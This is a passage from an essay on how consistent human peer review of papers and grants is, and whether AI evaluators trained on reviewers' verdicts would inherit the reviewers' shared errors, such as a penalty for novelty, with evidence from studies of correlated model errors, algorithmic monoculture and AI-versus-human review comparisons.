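A 23% disagreement rate is worse than it sounds, because most submissions get rejected and even two committees deciding at random would agree on most of them. The last row is more worrying for authors, since it means that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run its review process again with different people. Random decisions would have changed 77% of them, so the committees did better than chance, but not by much. Of the papers that one committee rejected in 2021, the other accepted 15%.

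Many of these disagreements were over papers that the area chairs, who make the recommendations, had marked as borderline. Counting those papers as agreements lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite verdicts.

Committees were no more consistent about the papers they liked best. NeurIPS gives a small number of papers a talk ("oral") or a short highlight ("spotlight") and the rest of the accepted ones only a poster. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for orals and spotlights and the other chose 25, with just three in common. Of the 48 spotlight recommendations that the two sides made, the other committee rejected the paper in 26 cases, or 54%. For ordinary posters the figure was 51%. A committee's special enthusiasm for a paper was therefore almost no guide to whether another committee would even accept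 it. (The six papers recommended for orals did slightly better, as the other committee gave all six a poster.)

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. They also estimate that NeurIPS could have accepted about a third of submissions, instead of a quarter, without making its decisions more arbitrary relative to chance.

The 2021 experiment also shows how a second committee can correct for noise in reviewing. NeurIPS accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. This let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected, while fatal flaws ruled out only four papers that one committee had accepted. Nobody has shown how many of the 92 were valuable, but a second review gives a paper that divides experts a much better chance of acceptance.

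The experiment can't show whether any of the 580 papers that neither committee accepted contained valuable ideas. If every expert underrated a paper, both committees would reject it, and their agreement would count as evidence of consistent reviewing.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that these two experiments remain the only direct measurements of their kind. Huang used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, and estimated that they would disagree with the first on 20–25% of papers. The disagreement rate showed no robust trend between 2017 and 2025, despite the huge growth in submissions. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS result, it somewhat overestimated how consistent committees were, so the true rate at ICLR may be a little higher.

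### Where the disagreement comes from

One obvious explanation is that some reviewers are harsher than others. Conferences can correct for this if they know each reviewer's habits, and NeurIPS did so in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

- *score* = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the part of a paper's score that all its reviewers share, *b* is how generous a reviewer usually is, and *ε* is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Fitting this model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *ε*. Reviewers' usual generosity therefore mattered fairly little, and about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion that the paper's other reviewers didn't share.

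Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and this much personal opinion in the scores. Roughly 60% of accepted papers were accepted again when review was simulated a second time, which is higher than the 50% observed in their experiment but within its margin of error. Adding reviewers made the simulated decisions more consistent, with diminishing returns.

Cortes and Lawrence call *f* a paper's objective quality, but that name is too generous here because *f* includes whatever reviewers have in common, including any shared prejudice. If every reviewer took two points off a paper because its approach was unfashionable, the deduction would appear as lower quality.

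### Checking the scores against citations

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked the 2014 reviewers' judgements against the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

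This is consistent with the medical journals whose reviewers could rank ordinary manuscripts but missed the top ones. But the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 probably exaggerates the contrast, because the accepted papers had all received fairly high scores, and correlations tend to shrink when one variable hardly varies. The agreement between committees also doesn't show the same asymmetry. In 2021, a second committee reversed about a third fewer decisions than chance would predict, both for acceptances and for rejections.

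Even a correlation of 0.22 is weak, since scores then account for only about 5% of the variation in citations among rejected papers. Some rejected papers later received thousands of citations, and the most cited one had more than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence don't identify the papers, but that year's rejections included the knowledge distillation paper.

Reviewers predicted citations a little better when NeurIPS asked them about impact directly. Besides giving the main score, they had to mark each paper as potentially having a major impact or as unlikely to have much. Among accepted papers, this mark had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. But the two committees agreed much less about impact (a correlation of 0.27) than about the main score (0.55), even though the main score was less useful for predicting citations. An automated evaluator would have the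 same problem if its developers chose the target that humans agree on most.

Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. If so, an important but badly explained idea could easily end up with both unconfident reviewers and few citations.

### Grant reviewers

Grant reviewers seem to agree even less. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) imitated NIH's review process as closely as possible, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also disagreed on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research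 it proposed.

This result may not apply to the whole system, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so reviewers were trying to tell good ones from other good ones. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee tested how much this matters, using 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three reviewers. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, so 1 is perfect agreement. Across all 72 applications it was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, the estimates were low and sometimes exactly zero.

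Grant reviewers can probably distinguish strong applications from weak ones. That may not help a funder who can afford only the top tenth, because it has to choose among the strongest applications, which reviewers struggle to rank. Erosheva and colleagues add that reviewers might rank the best applications more accurately if funders asked them to compare only those, instead of scoring the whole pool on one scale.

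*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern. Under a hypothetical funding cut-off, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

Discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them when Pier et al. (2017) had four mock NIH panels score the same applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the results as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, while agreement between panels was −0.05.

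A funder normally has only one panel per application, so if the reviewers converged, it would reasonably assume they had found the right answer. Agreement in the scores that automated evaluators learn from is often misleading in the same way. Reviewers settle on ICLR's public scores after reading each other's comments, for example, so some of the apparent agreement comes from reviewers adjusting to one another.

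Newer evidence suggests that reviewers agree moderately well in some settings. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 usually regarded as good. Earlier studies put the figure for a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37, and at those levels a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

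Like Cortes and Lawrence, Hesselberg and colleagues found that consistently harsh or lenient reviewers explained little of the disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

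The most favourable result comes from the European Union's Marie Curie research fellowships and training grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts on each proposal, usually three, even before they met to discuss it. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain this, because if nearly every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing on which is best.

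### The penalty for novelty

Unlike these studies, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) tested whether reviewers are biased against a particular kind of work. For this paper, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesigned a real competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related diseases. Researchers submitted 150 proposals of about six pages each. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers, some of them specialists in these diseases, and each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or what other reviewers thought.

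The organisers assigned proposals at random, so any difference between specialists' scores and other people's had to come from the reviewers. Specialists normally get the proposals in their own area, in which case their scores might differ just because the proposals do.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords that described it with those of the reviewer's own publications. Reviewers closest to a topic gave scores about one point lower than those furthest away, a large difference given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. The lower scores seem to rule out simple favouritism towards one's own field. The closest reviewers were not especially hard on novel proposals, as they should have been if rivalry were the motive. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems, whereas a proposal's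 merits are easier for anyone to see.

The choice of reviewers could greatly change the outcome. When the researchers ranked the 150 proposals by the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved about 32 places from its rank based on all its reviewers' scores.

The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never occurred together in PubMed, a database covering most of the medical literature. In their simplest model, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

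If marking down novel proposals is an error, reviewers seem to share it. Scores for highly novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for other proposals, so reviewers weren't split between admirers and sceptics. Averaging the scores of about 14 reviewers per proposal, far more than most funders use, didn't remove the penalty. Bringing in outsiders wouldn't remove it either, because although they gave higher scores in general, they marked down novel proposals by about as much as specialists did.

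The reviewers may have been right, however. Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random, but they couldn't make the same proposal more or less novel, so they had to compare different proposals and adjust for differences in topic, length and the author's publication record. Further adjustments left the estimate unchanged, which makes a hidden difference less likely. But the researchers concede that very novel proposals might have worse prospects on average, and the study didn't track what became of the proposals.

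Even if novel proposals have worse prospects on average, their low scores could still lead a funder to miss valuable work. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers have more variable results and a better chance of becoming very highly cited. A funder who wants a few big successes might gladly accept a lower average. But a reviewer who has to give one number for likely impact can't describe a proposal that will probably fail but would matter enormously if it worked.

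In the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues, by contrast, journal editors seemed to prefer novel manuscripts. Both studies measured novelty by unusual combinations, so the difference fits Gross and Bergstrom's explanation that experts doubt a surprising idea until they see results.

### Results that reviewers don't want

It is easier to show that reviewers are wrong to mark something down if everything else is held fixed. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, did this with an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it later. Psychologists disagreed about this at the time, and behaviourists, who favoured using rewards to change behaviour, mostly denied that rewards had this effect.

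Mahoney sent versions of the manuscript to 75 reviewers for a leading behaviourist journal, and 67 replied. All versions had the same introduction and description of the method. In one, the data showed that rewards did no harm. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves so that the same data showed the reverse. A third version had no results, and two more had ambiguous results that were interpreted in opposite ways.

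| Average score (0–6) | Results support reviewers' view | Results contradict it | No results given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers thought the topic equally relevant in every version. But they rated the same method much lower when it produced a result they presumably disliked, and their average recommendation fell from acceptance with moderate revisions to somewhere between major revisions and rejection. Ambiguous results did worst, whichever interpretation came with them.

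Mahoney had accidentally left a mistake in the manuscript, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three. Only 25% of reviewers noticed the mistake when the results supported their view, compared with 71% when the results contradicted it.

Some of this behaviour is defensible. A result that contradicts a well-supported theory is more likely to be wrong, so it makes sense to look harder for a mistake. The suspicious reviewers did find a real one, but the favourable version contained the same mistake and most of its reviewers let it through. Reviewers who check only unwelcome results will keep finding problems in them, and will grow more confident in the theory than the evidence justifies.

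Mahoney's experiment had only 12 to 14 reviewers for each version and covered one journal and one dispute. He also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a larger randomised trial by Emerson and colleagues, which had a similar design. They gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, scored its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* reports an experiment with reviewers for a psychology conference that also suggests a preference for positive results.

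These later experiments support Mahoney's finding that results affect how reviewers judge methods. They don't test whether reviewers resist results that threaten their own theory, because a finding of no difference is mainly disappointing rather than threatening. Such resistance is closer to what happens when experts dismiss an unorthodox idea, and Mahoney's small study is still the most direct test of it among these experiments.

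Reviewers also miss errors when nobody has given them a reason to be biased. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe a well-known test of this in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*. Reviewers found on average two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and 16% found none. A machine that checked every paper equally thoroughly would improve on this, and might also treat unwelcome results more fairly.

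### Why consistency isn't enough

As a group, Mahoney's reviewers leaned against the unwelcome result, but individually they hardly agreed with each other. They expected their agreement on whether to publish, measured by the intraclass correlation, to be about 0.72, but it was 0.30. For the quality of the method, they expected 0.69 and the actual figure was 0.03. A journal that saw only this disagreement might train its reviewers or appoint more. Mahoney warned that this could backfire, since reviewers would agree perfectly if they all had the same bias.

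Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with a hypothetical committee that accepts papers by their number of references. Its decisions would be perfectly consistent but have little to do with merit. They argue that if committees will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for their mistakes to differ, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

Noise in reviewing gives unpopular papers a chance. Suppose a paper has a 15% chance of acceptance at each conference, independently of the others. If it is submitted to four conferences, it has a 48% chance of being accepted by at least one. If all four used the same automated evaluator, and it gave the same answer each time, a paper rejected by the first would be rejected by all of them.

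*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to score and revise papers. It repeats the NeurIPS two-committee design with AI reviewers to show that the system's evaluations are reliable. Such a test can show that an evaluator's scores vary little by chance, but two copies of a model that underrates unfamiliar ideas would also pass, because they would agree with each other.

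## What an evaluator trained on human verdicts can learn

Whether an evaluator trained to predict reviewers' scores can outperform the reviewers depends on what kind of mistakes they made.

### Averaging removes noise but keeps shared error

Suppose judge *i* gives a paper the score

- *score*ᵢ = *v* + *u* + *e*ᵢ

where *v* is the paper's true value, *u* is an error that all the judges make about this paper, and *e*ᵢ is the judge's individual noise. Cortes and Lawrence's *f* was *v* and *u* added together.

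Let *s*² be the variance of one judge's total error (*u* plus *e*ᵢ), and let *r* be the fraction of it that comes from *u*. Averaging *n* judges divides the individual part by *n* but leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average's error is

- *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.4, adding judges soon stops helping:

| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
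| Variance of the average's error | 1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.4006 |
| Independent judges who would do as well | 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A thousand of these judges give as much information as two and a half independent ones, and a million would give no more. The value of 0.4 for *r* is only an illustration. Nobody can measure *r* for reviewers without knowing the papers' true value, and it is surely higher for some kinds of paper than others.

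A model trained to minimise its squared error learns to predict the average score reviewers give similar papers. This removes individual noise and even some shared errors. If all three reviewers misread a paper because of one badly labelled graph, the mistake won't recur in similar papers, so the model won't learn it. But if reviewers always take two points off for an unfashionable approach, a paper that takes one and deserves 7 gets scores scattered around 5. The model learns to predict about 5, and more training data brings its prediction closer to 5.

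Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much a model that imitates a judge can gain in this way. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from personality-test results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scales to that psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

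| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the actual diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models beat the psychologists they imitated because they were consistent, whereas a psychologist might judge the same results differently on different days. Averaging the psychologists' judgements removed most of this inconsistency, so a model of the average was no more accurate than the average itself. Learning from the diagnoses themselves improved accuracy far more, although 0.46 is slightly too high because Goldberg fitted and tested that sum on the same patients.

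In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng had a language model rate ICLR submissions on seven qualities, such as originality and soundness, and fitted a weighted sum of the ratings to human scores for 150 submissions. On 147 others, the weighted sum had a rank correlation of 0.42 with a single human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Jiang and Ng take this as a sign that the system is approaching human-level performance.

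The error model suggests a higher standard, which is the correlation between one reviewer's verdict and the average verdict of all possible reviewers. If two reviewers correlate at 0.41, that correlation is about √0.41, or 0.64. The system falls well short of this, and even a system that predicted that average exactly would reproduce all of the reviewers' shared error.

### When students outperform their teachers

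Models sometimes far outperform the sources they learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were all different, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

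The model always had to give its most probable answer instead of sampling from the range of answers it had seen. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that this works in the simplest case, where a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes replies at random.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, since it then learns law mainly from lawyers. Conferences try to get the same benefit by matching papers to specialists. This probably doesn't reduce the penalty for novelty, since specialists and outsiders marked down novel proposals by about the same amount in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues.

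Another hopeful result is "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers outperforms the weaker model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's answers recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The strong model already had a lot of knowledge, and the weaker model's answers mainly specified the task.

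Whether this would work for research evaluation depends on which errors the student learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Unfortunately, a language model can easily represent a rule like "mark down unfamiliar approaches", because it can tell which approaches are rare in its training text. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its statistical framework, training on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth, however many labels there are.

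### The horizon problem

Citations can contradict the reviewers, but developers who use them as a training target have to stop counting at some point. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026), for instance, defines a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years but in practice counts them over a finite period. A paper that becomes widely cited only after that period enters the training data as an example of low-impact work.

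In an invented example, Paper A gets 10 citations a year for its first five years, then 4 a year for five years, then 2, then 1. Paper B gets 1 a year for its first five years, then 7, then 20, then 25.

| Total citations after | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 12 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 30 | 50 | 70 | 74 | 85 |
| Paper B | 3 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 265 |

An evaluator trained on totals from the first ten years learns that A is better than B. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers are systematically slow to gain recognition, so the errors in such labels don't average out as random noise would. An early cut-off therefore has the same effect as a shared error against novelty. Review scores have the same problem in an extreme form, because reviewers give them before anyone has used the work.

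The flip also occurs in real data. Costas, van Leeuwen and van Raan (2009), in *Is scientific literature subject to a 'sell-by-date'?*, sorted 8.3 million papers by how long each took to collect half of its citations, compared with other papers of the same year and field. About 20% were "delayed" and 10% were "flashes in the pan". When citations were counted over three years, the flashes in the pan scored highest and the delayed papers scored below the average for their fields. Over 20 years, the delayed papers scored highest, at about twice the average, and the flashes in the pan scored lowest.

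Some of this follows from the definitions, since a paper can't count as delayed unless its citations come late. But the definitions don't require delayed papers to have more citations in total, and the delayed papers averaged 34 each, compared with 14 for the flashes in the pan. The sample includes only papers with at least five citations, so it leaves out the many slow papers that never reached that number.

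Specialists in citation statistics generally worry less about how long citations are counted. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) concludes that short counting periods are justified because longer ones change the indicators little and because delayed recognition is exceptional. That is reasonable for comparing universities, where a few papers recognised late hardly affect the average, but it doesn't help someone looking for those papers.

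Waiting longer would make the labels better, but an evaluator trained on 20-year citation counts could learn only from research at least 20 years old. A field as young as alignment research would provide almost no training data.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If one evaluator misses an idea, another company's model might still recognise it. How much a second model helps depends on how similar the models' errors are.

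Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

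This overstates the similarity somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and unrelated test-takers would often choose the same ones. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors than other models did, which tempting answers alone wouldn't explain. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less likely to catch each other's remaining ones.

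Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. Each grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers when they matched its own. It also gave too little credit to more accurate models, marking their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An evaluator that shares the experts' assumptions could likewise underrate a correct but unorthodox proposal.

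The formula for averaging judges applies here too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

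Human panels did better in this comparison, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. However, Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people chose, so an error that most people share could not count against the panels. The task is also far simpler than judging research.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores for ICLR 2026 papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models evidently have something in common that human reviewers don't. It could be a shared error or something true about the papers that people overlook, and the correlations don't distinguish between the two.

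Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers are more diverse. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, but all the systems together found 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and found that correlations between the errors different systems caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

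Those correlations are similar to Kohli's, but the conclusions differ because the judges' answers are combined differently. In a vote, several models that share an error can outvote one that is right. In a search for planted errors, only one system needs to find each error, so even partly independent systems add a lot. But pooling also adds up every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is limited evidence that all current systems may share some weaknesses.

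### When everyone uses the same evaluator

A more accurate evaluator can make the overall result worse if everyone adopts it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both choose it, the two hires are worse on average than if both had used their human rankings.

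The same can happen with research funding. Suppose two funders take turns, each funding one of three proposals, only one of which is valuable. A human panel ranks the valuable proposal first 50% of the time, and a shared AI evaluator does so 60% of the time. When either doesn't, the valuable proposal is equally likely to come second or last.

- If both funders use the evaluator, they fund its top two choices, which include the valuable proposal 80% of the time (60% plus half of the other 40%).
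- If each funder has its own independent panel, whoever chooses first funds the valuable proposal 50% of the time. If that panel misses it, the other funder prefers it to the one remaining rival 62.5% of the time. Together they fund it 81% of the time.

The loss occurs because the funder who chooses second must take the evaluator's second choice, whereas a separate panel would have given a fresh opinion. Either funder would still do better by switching to the evaluator, so neither has a reason not to switch.

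The effect in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the evaluator is right 65% of the time. It also depends on the panels being independent. If human panels already share most of their errors, replacing them with one evaluator loses much less.

Other work is fairly reassuring about the overall harm from monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much total welfare a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Among the markets where firms used AI, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

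Individual applicants can still lose out. When 20 simulated firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant the models underrated would have had nowhere else to apply.

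### The case for the machine

All of this assumes that an evaluator learns from little besides human verdicts. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of other text, and they differ from reviewers in ways that could affect how they judge dismissed ideas.

**Breadth.** In their last experiment, Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions that required two facts when no expert knew both. They argue that it can if the experts' knowledge fits into a common structure. This supports the idea that a model might see uses for a paper outside the paper's own field. If the argument is right, evaluators should have the largest advantage over specialists on papers that other disciplines later take up, and little or no advantage on papers whose value lies within their own field. Other disciplines took up most of the sleeping beauties that Ke and colleagues studied.

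A model has no theory of its own to defend and no rival to keep out of a journal. Unlike Mahoney's reviewers, it should therefore give a paper's methods the same score whichever way the results come out. This would be easy to test by swapping the results and leaving everything else unchanged. But a model trained on those reviewers' scores would learn to score the methods lower when the results were unwelcome, so the advantage depends on where its training verdicts came from.

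Journals hardly ever reconsider papers they rejected ten years ago, because reviewers have little time. A model could reread an entire archive every year, though it would gain nothing from this unless its knowledge was updated between readings. Rereading is the best answer to Stent's argument that some discoveries are premature, because the model could recognise such a discovery later, once other work connects it to accepted knowledge. If the approach works, the scores of some old papers should rise after a relevant discovery elsewhere and before their own citations rise.

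**An evaluator may have knowledge that the verdicts ignored.** Its training data may include a failed replication, or an obscure result supporting a proposal, that no reviewer mentioned. It may also provide useful signals that it was not trained to report. One is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses perplexity to identify surprising papers. The method fails if the model was trained on the papers, and it may miss breakthroughs that consist of a new technique or dataset described in ordinary language.

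If models do use such knowledge, they should agree with the experts less often when the experts are wrong than when they are right, so *b* should be lower than *a* in the earlier notation for pairs of ideas. If the shared-error argument is right, *b* will stay close to *a*, training on more verdicts won't lower *b*, and models from different companies will miss the same ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar prediction about alignment research, where such errors would also go unnoticed.

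The two arguments can both be right, but about different evaluators. A model that uses review scores only to learn what the task is could keep much of its own knowledge, while heavy training to match the scores rewards a model for discarding whatever reviewers ignored. Heavily trained evaluators will probably share reviewers' mistakes, because matching them improves the training score.

### Searching an archive of dismissed ideas

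Suppose an archive contains 9,000 dismissed ideas, of which 100 are valuable. If an evaluator flags 60% of the valuable ideas and 10% of the other 8,900, it flags 60 + 890 = 950 ideas, of which about 6% are valuable.

The evaluator would still save a lot of reading. One in 16 of the ideas it flags would be valuable, compared with one in 90 in the whole archive. To find 60 valuable ideas, someone would have to read about 960 flagged ideas, or about 5,400 without the evaluator.

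Fewer false alarms would help more than a better catch rate. If the evaluator caught 90% of the valuable ideas with the same false-alarm rate, 9% of the ideas it flagged would be valuable. If it still caught only 60% but wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, 40% of the 149 ideas it flagged would be valuable.

Valuable ideas may also be much rarer than one in 90. About one in a thousand of the neglected medical papers that van Raan and Winnink studied gained recognition in the following five years. At that rate the archive would contain nine valuable ideas, and the evaluator would flag about five of them along with 899 others.

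An evaluator trained on expert verdicts would probably struggle to reach even 60% and 10%. Experts gave low scores to everything in the archive, so an evaluator that imitated them well would do the same, and it would have little basis for ranking one dismissed idea above another. Its accuracy on ordinary submissions would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the archive, because most ordinary submissions are easier to tell apart.

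Somebody also has to check the 950 flagged ideas. If the experts who dismissed them do the checking, they may well dismiss the 60 valuable ones again for the same reasons, unless the evaluator can provide evidence they hadn't seen or suggest a cheap experiment that would settle the question.

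## Machine reviews compared with human reviews

An evaluator trained on reviewers' scores tends to repeat the errors they share. But in many comparisons of AI and human reviewers, researchers simply gave a general-purpose language model a manuscript and some instructions. Such a model is less likely to reproduce reviewers' habits, so its judgments could in principle differ from theirs in useful ways.

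### AI reviews against well-paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the result most favourable to AI. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to journals. Specialists in the paper's field choose reviewers from other institutions. rapidPeer pays these reviewers well and tells them that a good review will probably bring more paid work. The reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, and they must read all of it and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. These reviewers are much harder to beat than the unpaid and often hurried reviewers journals rely on.

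*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test using 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a tailored prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in seven areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

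King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87–100% of pairs, overall and in every area. When GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript, it ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never ranked the human one higher in both orders. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews, and they cited no invented sources.

A model might favour another model's writing, so three former journal editors also judged ten of the pairs without knowing that AI had written one review in each. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). Ten pairs is a small sample, but the AI reviews also kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in an AI's style. The AI reviews therefore seem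 to have been better as feedback.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other researchers' objections to the study. They say that the sample contained little qualitative work, that a language model drew up the areas of comparison, and that the former editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. The last objection matters most for dismissed ideas, because an editor from outside the field can tell whether a review is thorough and specific but may not notice that it has misjudged an unusual approach.

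None of the measures tests whether a reviewer can recognise an idea ahead of its time. The closest, "theory and idea", rates the quality of a review's comments on a paper's ideas, but a reviewer can comment shrewdly on an idea while badly underestimating it. rapidPeer also tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, so the study has no verdicts to check against later events. King and Worthington mention in their introduction that human reviewers resist unorthodox findings and that AI reviewers fail to reward novelty, but they did not design their experiment to measure either.

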